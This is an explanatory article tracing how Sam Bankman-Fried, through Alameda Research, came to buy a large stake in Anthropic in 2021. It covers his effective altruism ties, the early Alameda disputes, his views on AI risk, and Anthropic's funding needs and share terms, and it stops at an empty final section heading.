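# How Sam Bankman-Fried and Alameda Research came to invest in Anthropic

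## Bankman-Fried, Alameda and effective altruism before the deal

In late 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, the 29-year-old founder of the crypto exchange FTX, put about $500 million into Anthropic, an AI company then less than a year old. He bought the shares through the group of companies around Alameda Research, his crypto trading firm. FTX and Alameda went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The managers of the bankrupt companies sold the shares in 2024.

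By then, Bankman-Fried had belonged to the effective altruism movement for most of his adult life. Its members lent him his first large sums and staffed his first offices. Many of them worried about the dangers of AI years before most investors thought about the subject.

### Effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. It grew out of an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost anyone would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, and Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe similar help to children who die of preventable diseases far away. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) with his colleague Toby Ord, added that charities achieve very different amounts per dollar,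 so donors should compare them and give to the best.

*Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher 2022) puts the cost of saving one life through malaria and deworming programs at about $2,000. (Sequoia Capital, an investor in FTX, published this flattering profile, but it is still useful because Fisher interviewed Bankman-Fried and his early colleagues at length.) At that cost, a trader who donates $1 million saves 500 people, which few charity workers could match in person. This is the case for earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. The argument holds only if the harm the job does is not greater than the good the donations do.

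AI risk is the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, or that people misuse it with catastrophic results. Part of the movement came to see it as one of the most important problems by applying the same arithmetic to the future. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, as many as $16 million would save at Fisher's price. If future generations count as well, the number becomes enormous. This concern with the far future is called longtermism, and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) lists the survival of humanity's distant descendants among the movement's most prominent causes. Longtermists focused on AI because they thought it could plausibly cause such a catastrophe, and because so few people were working to prevent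 one that extra money would make a large difference.

The weak point is the "one in a million" figure, because nobody can measure it and the conclusion depends on the guess. Many effective altruists therefore kept giving to global health or animal welfare, where donors can check results.

### From MIT to Alameda

Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford law professors, raised him as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much well-being they produce overall. In his first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied physics, he became a vegan and organized a campaign against factory farming. Fraternity friends then introduced him to MacAskill, who was visiting to recruit students to earning to give and persuaded him easily.

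Accounts differ slightly on when Bankman-Fried and MacAskill met. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* says they met in 2013. Fisher puts the meeting shortly before Bankman-Fried's summer 2013 internship at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, which MacAskill had suggested. Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite* (2023) has MacAskill making his case in the fall of 2012. All these dates fall in Bankman-Fried's third year at university.

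He joined Jane Street full-time after graduating in 2014, well before he had a fortune, and gave away half his income. His largest donations went to two of effective altruism's central organizations: CEA and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill had also helped to found.

The firm also taught him a way of thinking about risk. Traders there judged a bet by its expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A risk-neutral trader is indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100. Most people sensibly prefer the certain $50, because a second $50 matters less to them than the first. Bankman-Fried told Fisher that he saw little excuse for such caution in someone who plans to give the money away, because a starving child does not care which donor sends the help. On this view, an altruist should take a bet with a big enough prize even if it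 will probably fail, though the argument does not justify betting other people's money.

Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017. Caroline Ellison, a colleague there and a fellow effective altruist, told Fisher that he quit "not to do anything in particular". MacAskill then offered him a job as director of business development at CEA in Berkeley, California, and according to Fisher, he came across crypto by chance in the free weeks before it began. But in Lewis's biography, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's article *This Is Effective Altruism*, he left because he had concluded that he could earn more elsewhere, even if Jane Street paid him perhaps $75 million a year, and he estimated that crypto could bring in $1 million a day. He worked at CEA only through October and November.

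Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda Research that same fall with Tara Mac Aulay, a former CEO of CEA who was already trading crypto on her own account. Fisher leaves her out and presents Alameda as the discovery of one man in a Berkeley apartment. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) traces the idea to conversations among effective altruists about the quickest way to raise money for the movement. According to a passage from Lewis quoted in *How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite*, Mac Aulay's trading success convinced Bankman-Fried that a crypto hedge fund might make him a billion dollars.

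Alameda's first big trade took advantage of bitcoin costing about 10 percent more in Japan than in the United States. Alameda bought bitcoin in the United States, sold it in Japan, brought the proceeds back and repeated the process. The hard part was finding a bank that would handle the transfers. A Japanese graduate student from the EA network opened an account at a small rural bank that was willing to do so. After that, Alameda mainly lacked capital. According to the crypto news site DL News, it had started with about half a million dollars left over from Bankman-Fried's Jane Street bonus.

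### The lenders and the first employees

Crypto investors outside effective altruism did not take Alameda's founders seriously, and the company's funding came from people within the movement. Semafor reported, based on documents it had seen, that Luke Ding, a former currency trader turned philanthropist, lent Alameda $6 million in January 2018. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who would later back Anthropic too, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. The interest rate was 43 percent, or about $47 million a year on a loan of Tallinn's size, which would be ruinous for most businesses. Alameda could hope to pay it because four round trips at 10 percent each would, in principle, return more than 43 percent on the money traded.

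Other accounts give different sums. Fisher says only that a "good chunk" of an initial $50 million came from Tallinn. Lewis says Tallinn lent $130 million and, according to DL News, puts the total from wealthy altruists at $170 million. Semafor's figures have the best support because they are based on documents, though Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor. There is no serious doubt that Tallinn lent the money, since he told Semafor by email why he had recalled the loans.

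Fisher writes that the first 15 people Bankman-Fried hired were all effective altruists. One reason was trust, because anyone with access to a crypto account can empty it in seconds. Lewis argues, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary, that Wall Street firms could not have produced the trust this work required. Idealism was another reason. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the founders pitched the job to recruits as "an EA thing". The two founders planned to donate half the company's profits to EA causes, and many executives also meant to give away most of their salaries.

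Ellison left Jane Street for Alameda within weeks of hearing what Bankman-Fried was doing, and eventually became its CEO. Nishad Singh, another early recruit, was an effective altruist and a friend of Bankman-Fried's younger brother. He left Facebook to join Alameda and later ran engineering at FTX. Both Ellison and Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. Singh had earlier told Fisher: "All the employees, all the funding—everything was EA to start with."

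Semafor's reporter concluded that effective altruism had created Bankman-Fried, contrary to the usual story that he had created the movement. The evidence supports this for Alameda's first capital and employees, but the lenders and recruits acted as individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did not own the firm, though Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American arm.

### The split of 2018 and the warnings

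The arrangement broke down within months. Semafor found that by early 2018 Alameda had lost track of millions of dollars and had recorded some losses as profits. On March 22 Ding came to the Berkeley office and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans. Tallinn later said he had never heard of any mismanagement and had asked for his money back mainly because Bankman-Fried "seemed to have gotten other financing".

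In early April Mac Aulay and three other executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as CEO, and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and all four left, along with roughly half of the 30 employees. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, the executives had accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that they did not trust him to meet investors alone. Bouscal told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried did not separate money for trading from money for running the business. The executives also quarreled with him over ownership. Early executives believed he had agreed to hold 40 percent of the company, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as the sole owner.

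*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, gives a less negative account than those of some others who left. West thought Bankman-Fried was a bad CEO and agreed that the accounting was poor. But he recalled that Bankman-Fried let him tell prospective employees why they should not join, and that the company paid him for equity he had no signed claim to. He also believed the ownership story was more complicated than TIME implied.

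Four people told TIME that in 2018 Mac Aulay and others who had left took their complaints to leading figures in the movement: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, later co-CEO of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They said Bankman-Fried was dishonest with colleagues and had maneuvered to control the whole company. The replies disappointed them. Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay around the time of one call late that year, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". In emails among senior figures, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". A person with knowledge of the discussions told Semafor that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried stayed on the board until 2019.

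MacAskill gave his own account only in 2024. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he says that lawyers had advised him to stay silent and that investigators had objected to his speaking while they worked. He has since described the split as a management dispute that he learned of afterward, whereas TIME's sources say that the warnings began in the weeks before it. He remembers hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a poor manager, and that the people who left expected Alameda to fail. When it flourished, he took this as a sign that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. He adds that some of the former critics later traded on FTX or accepted grants from the Future Fund. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bankman-Fried was by then one of the largest sources of money in their field, and people had good reason to avoid falling out with him.

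The two sides disagree mainly about whether the warnings concerned competence or honesty, but they agree that the warnings were limited. None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX. The law firm Mintz, after dozens of interviews, found no evidence that anyone at CEA's parent organization knew of the fraud, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. That finding does not settle who had heard doubts about Bankman-Fried's character. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the parent organization's board, maintains in a statement quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* that some EA leaders had warning signs about him.

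### FTX and the fortune of 2021

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a small group of loyal colleagues, including Ellison. He started FTX in the spring of 2019. Fisher reports that Bankman-Fried gave the new company a 20 percent chance of success and went ahead because a successful exchange could earn billions of dollars a year. To a risk-neutral founder, a 20 percent chance of earning $1 billion a year is worth $200 million a year, which was enough to justify the attempt.

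FTX ran a marketplace where customers deposited money or crypto, traded with one another, and paid fees. Many traded derivatives such as futures and options, which are contracts whose value depends on cryptocurrency prices. Alameda traded for its own profit. It was also the main market maker on FTX, meaning it stood ready to buy or sell when no other customer would, sometimes at a loss, to attract business to the exchange. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, and by August 2021 he owned about 90 percent of Alameda. He therefore had a stake in the largest trader on a market he was supposed to run fairly for everyone. Prosecutors later showed that customers' deposits had flowed from FTX to Alameda.

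FTX grew fast during the crypto boom, and outside investors paid steeply rising prices for its shares. In the summer of 2021 it raised about $1 billion from Silicon Valley funds, including Sequoia. Fortune's *Sam Bankman-Fried* put its value then at $18 billion. It soon raised another $420.69 million from 69 investors, a figure chosen as a joke. The *Forbes* list of billionaires for 2022 put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion.

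He presented this fortune as a means of giving. Zillman (2021), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the conscience of a crypto billionaire*, reported that he frankly admitted he was in the business for the money but insisted he did not want it for himself. Most of the money existed only as the estimated value of his holdings. FTX's $18 billion valuation, for example, came from applying to every share the price that some investors had paid for a small stake. To pay for a large investment elsewhere, Bankman-Fried had to sell some of his holdings, borrow, or use cash his companies already held.

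## What Bankman-Fried said and funded on AI risk

Bankman-Fried discussed AI in several long interviews in 2022, within months of the Anthropic purchase. The interviews are useful evidence of what he believed soon after the deal, but he already had $500 million in an AI company and may have adjusted his views to fit the investment. Statements from 2021 or earlier would be better evidence of his motive, but his donations from that period are easier to establish than his opinions about AI.

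### His priorities before the purchase

By 2021 Bankman-Fried had spent years among people who worried about AI, but his own giving focused elsewhere. He told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he had given away $50 million to $100 million so far. Most of his effort had gone into pandemics, and the most money had probably gone to lobbying Congress and some states to prepare for the next pandemic. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked which grants he was proud of, he also mentioned work on democratic reform, but nothing on AI.

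80,000 Hours recorded the interview in February 2022 and released it in April. The Anthropic money was at least five times the donation total he stated, so he evidently did not count the purchase as a donation. He also said he had started setting up a formal foundation about six months earlier, which would be around August 2021. Before that he had made grants case by case, so his organized philanthropy was just beginning when he bought the shares.

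### What he said about AI afterward

In a January 6, 2022 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where he would give his next $1 million. He chose pandemic preparedness, with some of the money going to Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group in which his brother was heavily involved, and some to vaccine stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks early. He did not mention AI by name in the interview, but that doesn't show he was indifferent to it. Someone who has just put $500 million into AI can reasonably think that the next million would do more good elsewhere.

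He said much more to 80,000 Hours a month later. He called AI "super important" but was not confident about what to do. He saw a wide range of possible effects, from amazing to catastrophic, and did not think AI would be simply safe or unsafe. He was fairly worried that "nonaligned AI labs", apparently meaning labs without the right goals or enough concern for safety, would build very powerful AI first. An AI system that can improve itself might advance enormously within days, and the choices its makers had already built into it could then shape the long-run future. This is a plausible reason to back a lab that promises to be careful, though he did not mention Anthropic in that part of the interview.

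In the nine-minute discussion, he gave rough odds for when AI would transform the world but no probability of disaster. He thought the chance of such AI was extremely low within a year and moderately low within five, but said it "absolutely could be" within 25. He was skeptical of anyone who was more than 80 percent sure it would ever arrive. Earlier in the interview, he recalled effective altruists arguing that even a 1 percent chance of AI destroying the world this century would make the problem very important. He thought the logic had held up, but he didn't offer the 1 percent as his own estimate.

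One of Bankman-Fried's main uncertainties was how the risk from AI compared with the risks from biological threats and nuclear war. He thought the answer could change the right priorities by a factor of three to five. He said he was definitely not someone who believed only direct work on AI risk mattered.

He also found it hard to say what money could do about AI, though he could think of roughly $10 billion worth of projects for biological threats, including an early detection center for a billion or two. He said AI safety might absorb a gigantic sum if it depended on who could buy the most servers at a critical moment, but otherwise AI was "more of a thinking thing than a money thing". The Anthropic purchase fits the view that servers matter, since a company that trains large models spends heavily on computing power. When Wiblin asked whether he could spend $10 billion on AI safety in three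 years, he said yes, and that he would do it in a few weeks if that made sense.

By mid-2022 he had raised another difficulty, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that many things speed up both research on AI safety and research that makes AI more capable, so their overall effect on safety is confusing (*Sam Bankman-Fried - Crypto, Altruism, and Leadership*, 2022). This is a serious objection to funding any company that, like Anthropic, studies safety while building powerful models, but Bankman-Fried did not apply it to his own investment.

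He spoke about Anthropic again in November 2026, in an interview with The New York Times from prison. According to a summary of the newspaper's account in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), he was interested in the company partly because he and its co-founder Dario Amodei moved in the same tech circles and shared concerns about powerful AI. He also criticized the bankruptcy administrators for selling the shares. By then five years had passed, and he had an obvious interest in being remembered as a far-sighted investor with good intentions.

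### Why he accepted large gambles

Bankman-Fried was risk-neutral in philanthropy, as he had been in trading. In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. Up to that point, he thought, doubling the money would roughly double the good it did.

Cowen tested this attitude by asking whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried added some caveats but did not refuse. The table applies the same odds to a donor who starts with $10 billion and bets everything each time.

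| Rounds played | Chance of having anything left | Amount if every round succeeds | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $20 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 3 | 13% | $80 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 10 | 0.12% | $10.24 trillion | $12.2 billion |

The average rises by 2 percent per round, so a donor who looks only at the average never has a reason to stop. The main objection to Bankman-Fried's reasoning is that after ten rounds the donor has lost everything in more than 99.8 percent of cases, and the average comes entirely from a tiny chance of a huge fortune. Cowen compared it to the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game that has an infinite average payoff but that no sensible person would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that the player might also end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

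His own estimate gives the donor a reason to stop after three wins. If good uses for the money become scarce after $100 billion, a fourth win, which would bring the donor to $160 billion, is no longer worth the risk. But a donor who plans to stop after three rounds still has an 87 percent chance of ending with nothing.

The calculation also leaves out the harm done when a donor on whom many organizations depend loses the money. A listener to the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that Bankman-Fried might hold a third of all the wealth that donors had committed to effective altruism. When FTX collapsed, organizations had already made plans around his promises. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from his family foundation and then learned that the rest was on hold (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

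His attitude to risk helps explain why he was willing to bet so much on such a young company. It doesn't show whether he wanted to make money or save lives, since he could have applied the same arithmetic to either.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future. Nick Beckstead, who had spent years at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. According to Kahn, the fund's first-year target was somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion in grants. By September 1 it had awarded $160 million.

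The fund moved fast by the standards of philanthropy. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he was willing to give $100 million to a project without being close to certain that it would work. For small grants, the fund gave money to outside experts to distribute as they saw fit. He told Patel this was because dividing $100 million into grants of $25,000 would mean 4,000 applications, far more than his team could study properly. Staff checked all the large grants closely and a random sample of the small ones.

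Several of the largest awards that Kahn lists had little to do with AI specifically. The startup HelixNano received $10 million for work on a universal COVID-19 vaccine. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but its trustees declined the money after checking the donor. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million. Longview, a philanthropic organization that listed the fund's leaders Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers, received $15 million.

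The fund supported AI safety, but its overall total does not show how much money went to it. The introduction to Patel's interview mentions $100 million given that year to "AI + pandemic risk" but does not split the sum between the two. In February, Bankman-Fried had said only that he and his colleagues had started doing "a bit" of AI funding.

In September 2022, the fund announced the AI Worldview Prize, which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its published estimates about AI. The fund estimated a 20 percent chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2043, and a 60 percent chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund saw a 15 percent chance that humans would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or face a drastically diminished future. These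 are the fund's figures, not Bankman-Fried's, and they date from almost a year after the purchase.

The prize did not last long. The fund's team resigned together in November 2022, after FTX failed, and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants.

The Anthropic purchase was separate from the fund. Alameda's group bought the shares before the fund existed, and paid more than three times as much as the fund had awarded by September 2022. Unlike a grant, which returns no money to the donor, the purchase gave the group a stake in the company that could be sold later. The FTX estate eventually sold the shares for about $1.34 billion, according to the Chinese business article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly, "The most regrettable investment ever"), published by Huxiu in 2026.

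Buying shares can still make sense for an altruist, because the purchase funds the company and the investor can give away the proceeds if the company does well. But a donor who only wanted to support AI safety research could have given grants to researchers who were not also building a commercial product.

### Concern about AI, profit or influence

According to Grigera Naón, The New York Times gave worry about AI as part of the explanation for the investment. The best support from Bankman-Fried himself is his remark in February 2022 about the wrong labs building powerful AI first. It gives a specific reason to care about which companies succeed, and he made it before Anthropic was famous or people were publicly arguing about his shares. His membership in effective altruism makes his concern more credible. But when he talked about donations, he repeatedly gave pandemics more attention than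 AI, and he was unsure whether extra money would help with AI at all.

The simplest explanation for why he bought shares is that he expected a profit. His career consisted of looking for bets with a high average return, and a small company in a fast-moving field could offer one. Huxiu describes the purchase as an extraordinarily successful investment that he lost through fraud. It also reports that his defense lawyers wanted to use the stake at his trial as evidence of his business judgment, and that prosecutors wrote to the judge asking to exclude Anthropic's valuation. The lawyers' argument is little evidence of his motive, because they made it after the company's value had risen, and an investment can turn out well whatever the reason for making it.

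Bankman-Fried's desire for profit is also hard to separate from his concern about AI, because someone who is earning to give wants profits in order to donate them. By his own reasoning, a stake in a careful AI lab could do good both by helping the lab and by making money for other causes.

The argument that Bankman-Fried wanted standing and influence rests on how he behaved elsewhere. Grigera Naón notes that around the time of the purchase he was spending on politicians to gain influence in Washington. Ryan's *Behind SBF's Campaign of 'Excessive' Spending* describes a dinner he attended in early 2022 at the home of the investor Michael Kives, with Hillary Clinton, Jeff Bezos and Leonardo DiCaprio. He clearly valued access to powerful people, though he also gave altruistic reasons for some of his political spending. He told Patel that he had put $12 million behind Carrick Flynn, an unsuccessful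 congressional candidate in Oregon, because Flynn was the most outspoken candidate on pandemic preparedness.

Neither Grigera Naón nor Ryan claims that he bought the Anthropic shares for this purpose, and the company was an odd choice for someone seeking fame. It had about 40 employees and no public product, and few people outside the field had heard of it. A large stake might have raised his standing among people who worked on AI safety, but he already had a strong position among them as one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

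## Why Anthropic needed the money and took it

Anthropic began in January 2021 with a small group of people who had just left OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's research director, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. They planned to build some of the world's most capable AI models and use them for research on AI safety. This was expensive, and the company had no revenue until 2023. (The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, dates the founding to May 2021, which is when Anthropic announced its first funding.)

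### The split from OpenAI

Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that several former employees said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took AI safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Wall Street Journal gave the personal conflict more weight, in an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman kept co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever from running it. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Later quarrels were over who could work on the language models and who got credit for them. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly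 to the board and could not work with Brockman.

Amodei gave his own account of leaving OpenAI in July 2025 on the Big Technology Podcast, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). The host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked why he would leave when he was in charge of OpenAI's most advanced models and the company would carry on without him. Amodei replied that training the models gave him no control over when the company released them, how it governed itself or what it told the public. If the leaders are dishonest, he said, "you're just contributing to something bad." An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology, the newsletter behind the podcast, that OpenAI's decisions on releases, partnerships and funding had since become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic.

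These explanations are compatible, because someone who wants a lab to be careful needs enough power to make it careful. But most of the people giving them now work for competing companies and have reasons to make the other side look bad.

### Why the plan was expensive

The founders believed AI models improve predictably with scale. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that systems with fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of mental tasks when developers give them more computing power and data. He had seen this earlier at the Chinese search company Baidu, where his team's speech recognition improved smoothly as its models grew. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, but they are based on observation and could stop holding.

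OpenAI's language models followed the same pattern. According to Big Technology, GPT-2 was about ten times as large as the first GPT model, and GPT-3 was a hundred times as large as GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Amodei led the GPT-3 project and at times had more than half of OpenAI's computing power for it.

Amodei argued that safety researchers needed large models too. With Paul Christiano and others, he had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. He told Kantrowitz that the method did not work on the small GPT-1 model, and that he and his colleagues scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study such techniques. A lab that could afford only small models might therefore miss the dangers of large ones and the methods that work on them.

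Anthropic also wanted to influence other companies. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a lab adopts a safety practice and employees at other companies can then urge their bosses to copy it. He thinks this works better if the lab is a strong commercial competitor.

The objection is that such a lab builds the technology it fears and may push its rivals to move faster. Amodei accepts that safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. He concludes that the important choices are what to study, what to release and when. His argument holds only if Anthropic makes those choices better than its rivals would and does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

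The plan required a lot of money. If a model like GPT-3 cost at least $20 million to train, the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021 would cover at most six such models, even if it spent nothing on salaries. A model ten times as expensive would cost more than the whole sum. Amodei told investors that his team could match rivals at a tenth of their cost, but Anthropic would still need hundreds of millions of dollars as models grew.

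Selling access to the models would not have solved the problem soon. Amodei explained why to Kantrowitz using a hypothetical company that spends $100 million on its first model, $1 billion on the next and $10 billion on the one after that. Each model brings in twice its cost a year later, so each is profitable. But in the year the company receives $200 million from the first model, it spends $1 billion on the second, so it loses $800 million and needs investors to cover the gap.

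### The founders' ties to effective altruism

The plan appealed to effective altruists who worried about AI, and the founders already knew many of them. According to To Vima, Dario and Daniela Amodei were living in a group house in San Francisco in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela and married her the following year. He also served on OpenAI's board.

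In 2025 effective altruists compiled a longer list of connections. They wrote that Christiano also lived in the house and that he and Dario Amodei were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy at the time. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. He had also written a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Daniela recalled on a podcast that Dario was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008. Nolan found that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists.

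The list was a response to a 2025 Wired article in which Daniela Amodei called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term" and said she did not identify with it. Amanda Askell, an early employee and the former wife of William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Askell had signed the giving pledge too, as its 67th member.

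Many effective altruists found these statements evasive. One critic pointed to the wedding website of Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky, which described them as "excited about effective altruism", though others thought it unfair to use a personal page. Some critics were more worried that if Anthropic's leaders avoided a plain answer about something so easy to check, they might do the same on more important matters. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement replied that journalists often pick the most damaging quotes, but agreed that the ones in Wired gave a misleading picture on their own.

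People can share effective altruism's ideas and have friends in the movement without adopting its name, and they can change their minds. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists, so the movement was never united behind the company. But Daniela Amodei's remark that she was "not the expert" on effective altruism is hard to accept from someone married to one of its best-known figures. In 2021 these connections gave Anthropic access to rich people who already took AI risk seriously.

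### The first round and the money within reach

Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had lent money to Alameda in 2018, led the round. According to the EA Forum, other investors included James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried did not invest in this round.

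Schmidt told Big Technology that he had "essentially no data" on Anthropic's market, product or revenue. He invested because he believed in Dario Amodei as a scientist, and he expected Anthropic to be a very interesting research lab. Tallinn had a broader policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He later wrote that he had hesitated because an investment might look like approval of the company's plans. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest partly for that reason, and partly because he did not want a financial interest to bias his views.

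Accounts differ on how easily Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. Anjney Midha, an early investor and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave his account on the podcast 20VC in April 2026. According to Podcast Digest's summary, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, Midha introduced the founders to 22 firms, and 21 turned them down, most of them asking what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped for $500 million but lowered their target to $100 million, according to the same summary. The podcast's own notes, 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), also mention the 21 refusals.

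Midha's story almost certainly concerns the Series A. Podcast Digest calls it the seed round, the usual name for a startup's first small funding, but $100 million is close to what the Series A raised. Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, another summary of the interview, also places investors' doubts at the company's beginning. Podcast Digest includes Bankman-Fried and Amazon among those who understood the opportunity, but Bankman-Fried bought his shares after the Series A, and Amazon first invested in 2023.

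Tallinn remembers the market differently. He says Anthropic could have raised as much from venture capitalists without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms, but he thinks the founders did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape their early strategy. This fits a memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. According to To Vima, he argued in it that the ideal AI company would be 75 percent devoted to the public good and 25 percent to the market.

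Both men have reasons to remember it as they do. Midha looks more perceptive if nearly everyone else said no. Tallinn often hears that his money helped speed up AI, and that criticism is weaker if others would have invested anyway. Midha's figure is more specific, but it covers only the firms he approached. Both could be partly right, since venture capitalists might have funded the same team at a more ordinary company but refused one that put safety before profit.

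Neither account shows that Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's only option in late 2021. By then the company had employees, $124 million and some well-known backers, so it may have been easier to fund than in the spring. But he was one of the few investors who could supply about $500 million, as much as the founders had reportedly wanted at the start, and who also already believed that AI could be dangerous.

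### How Amodei and Bankman-Fried met, and on what terms

Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Grigera Naón's summary of The New York Times. This puts the introduction around the beginning of 2021, months before the purchase. Grigera Naón does not name the acquaintances, but the two men had many in common. Tallinn, for example, had lent money to Bankman-Fried and invested in Anthropic.

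Amodei told Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had probably met Bankman-Fried four or five times. A couple of people had warned him that Bankman-Fried was "hard to work with" and liked to "move fast and break things". His reaction was "Okay, welcome to Silicon Valley." Bankman-Fried was enthusiastic about AI and interested in making it safe, so Amodei thought it sensible to take his money. But he also sounded to Amodei like "a bad person to deal with every day", so Amodei decided to keep him off the board and sell him non-voting shares, which give a claim on the company's value but no say in its decisions.

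Kantrowitz's profile in Big Technology paraphrases Amodei as saying that he saw "red flags". Writers often quote the phrase as Amodei's own, but he did not use it in the interview. "Red flags" suggests signs of dishonesty, while the warnings Amodei described sound like complaints about a difficult colleague.

Amodei gave this account more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed, when he had good reason to show that he had been cautious. The terms are well supported, since Tallinn has also described the shares as non-voting, but Amodei is the only source for his reason for them. The founders had just left a company over who controlled it, and if Tallinn is right, they were wary of outside influence in general. They might have offered the same terms to any investor who wanted such a large stake.

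### What Anthropic could have known

In 2021 Bankman-Fried looked like a safe investor. Sequoia and other experienced firms had put money into FTX. They missed the fraud, so a research company with a few dozen employees could hardly have been expected to find it.

Anthropic was unusually close to people who knew about the trouble at Alameda. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, had heard the 2018 complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, according to TIME's sources. Tallinn, who denies knowing of any mismanagement, had recalled most of his loans. Dario Amodei has not said who warned him, and there is no evidence that Karnofsky or Tallinn did. If the more serious complaints reached him in 2021, "hard to work with" understates them. If they did not, people within one small community failed to share information that an AI company needed before accepting about $500 million.

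Anthropic could also have asked where the cash was coming from, as a careful seller might have. Most of Bankman-Fried's wealth was on paper, and he was known to control both FTX and Alameda. He might have lied, as he lied to others, so the question might not have stopped the deal. Still, the limits that Amodei describes concerned Bankman-Fried's power over Anthropic, not whose money he was spending.

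### Whether the limits worked

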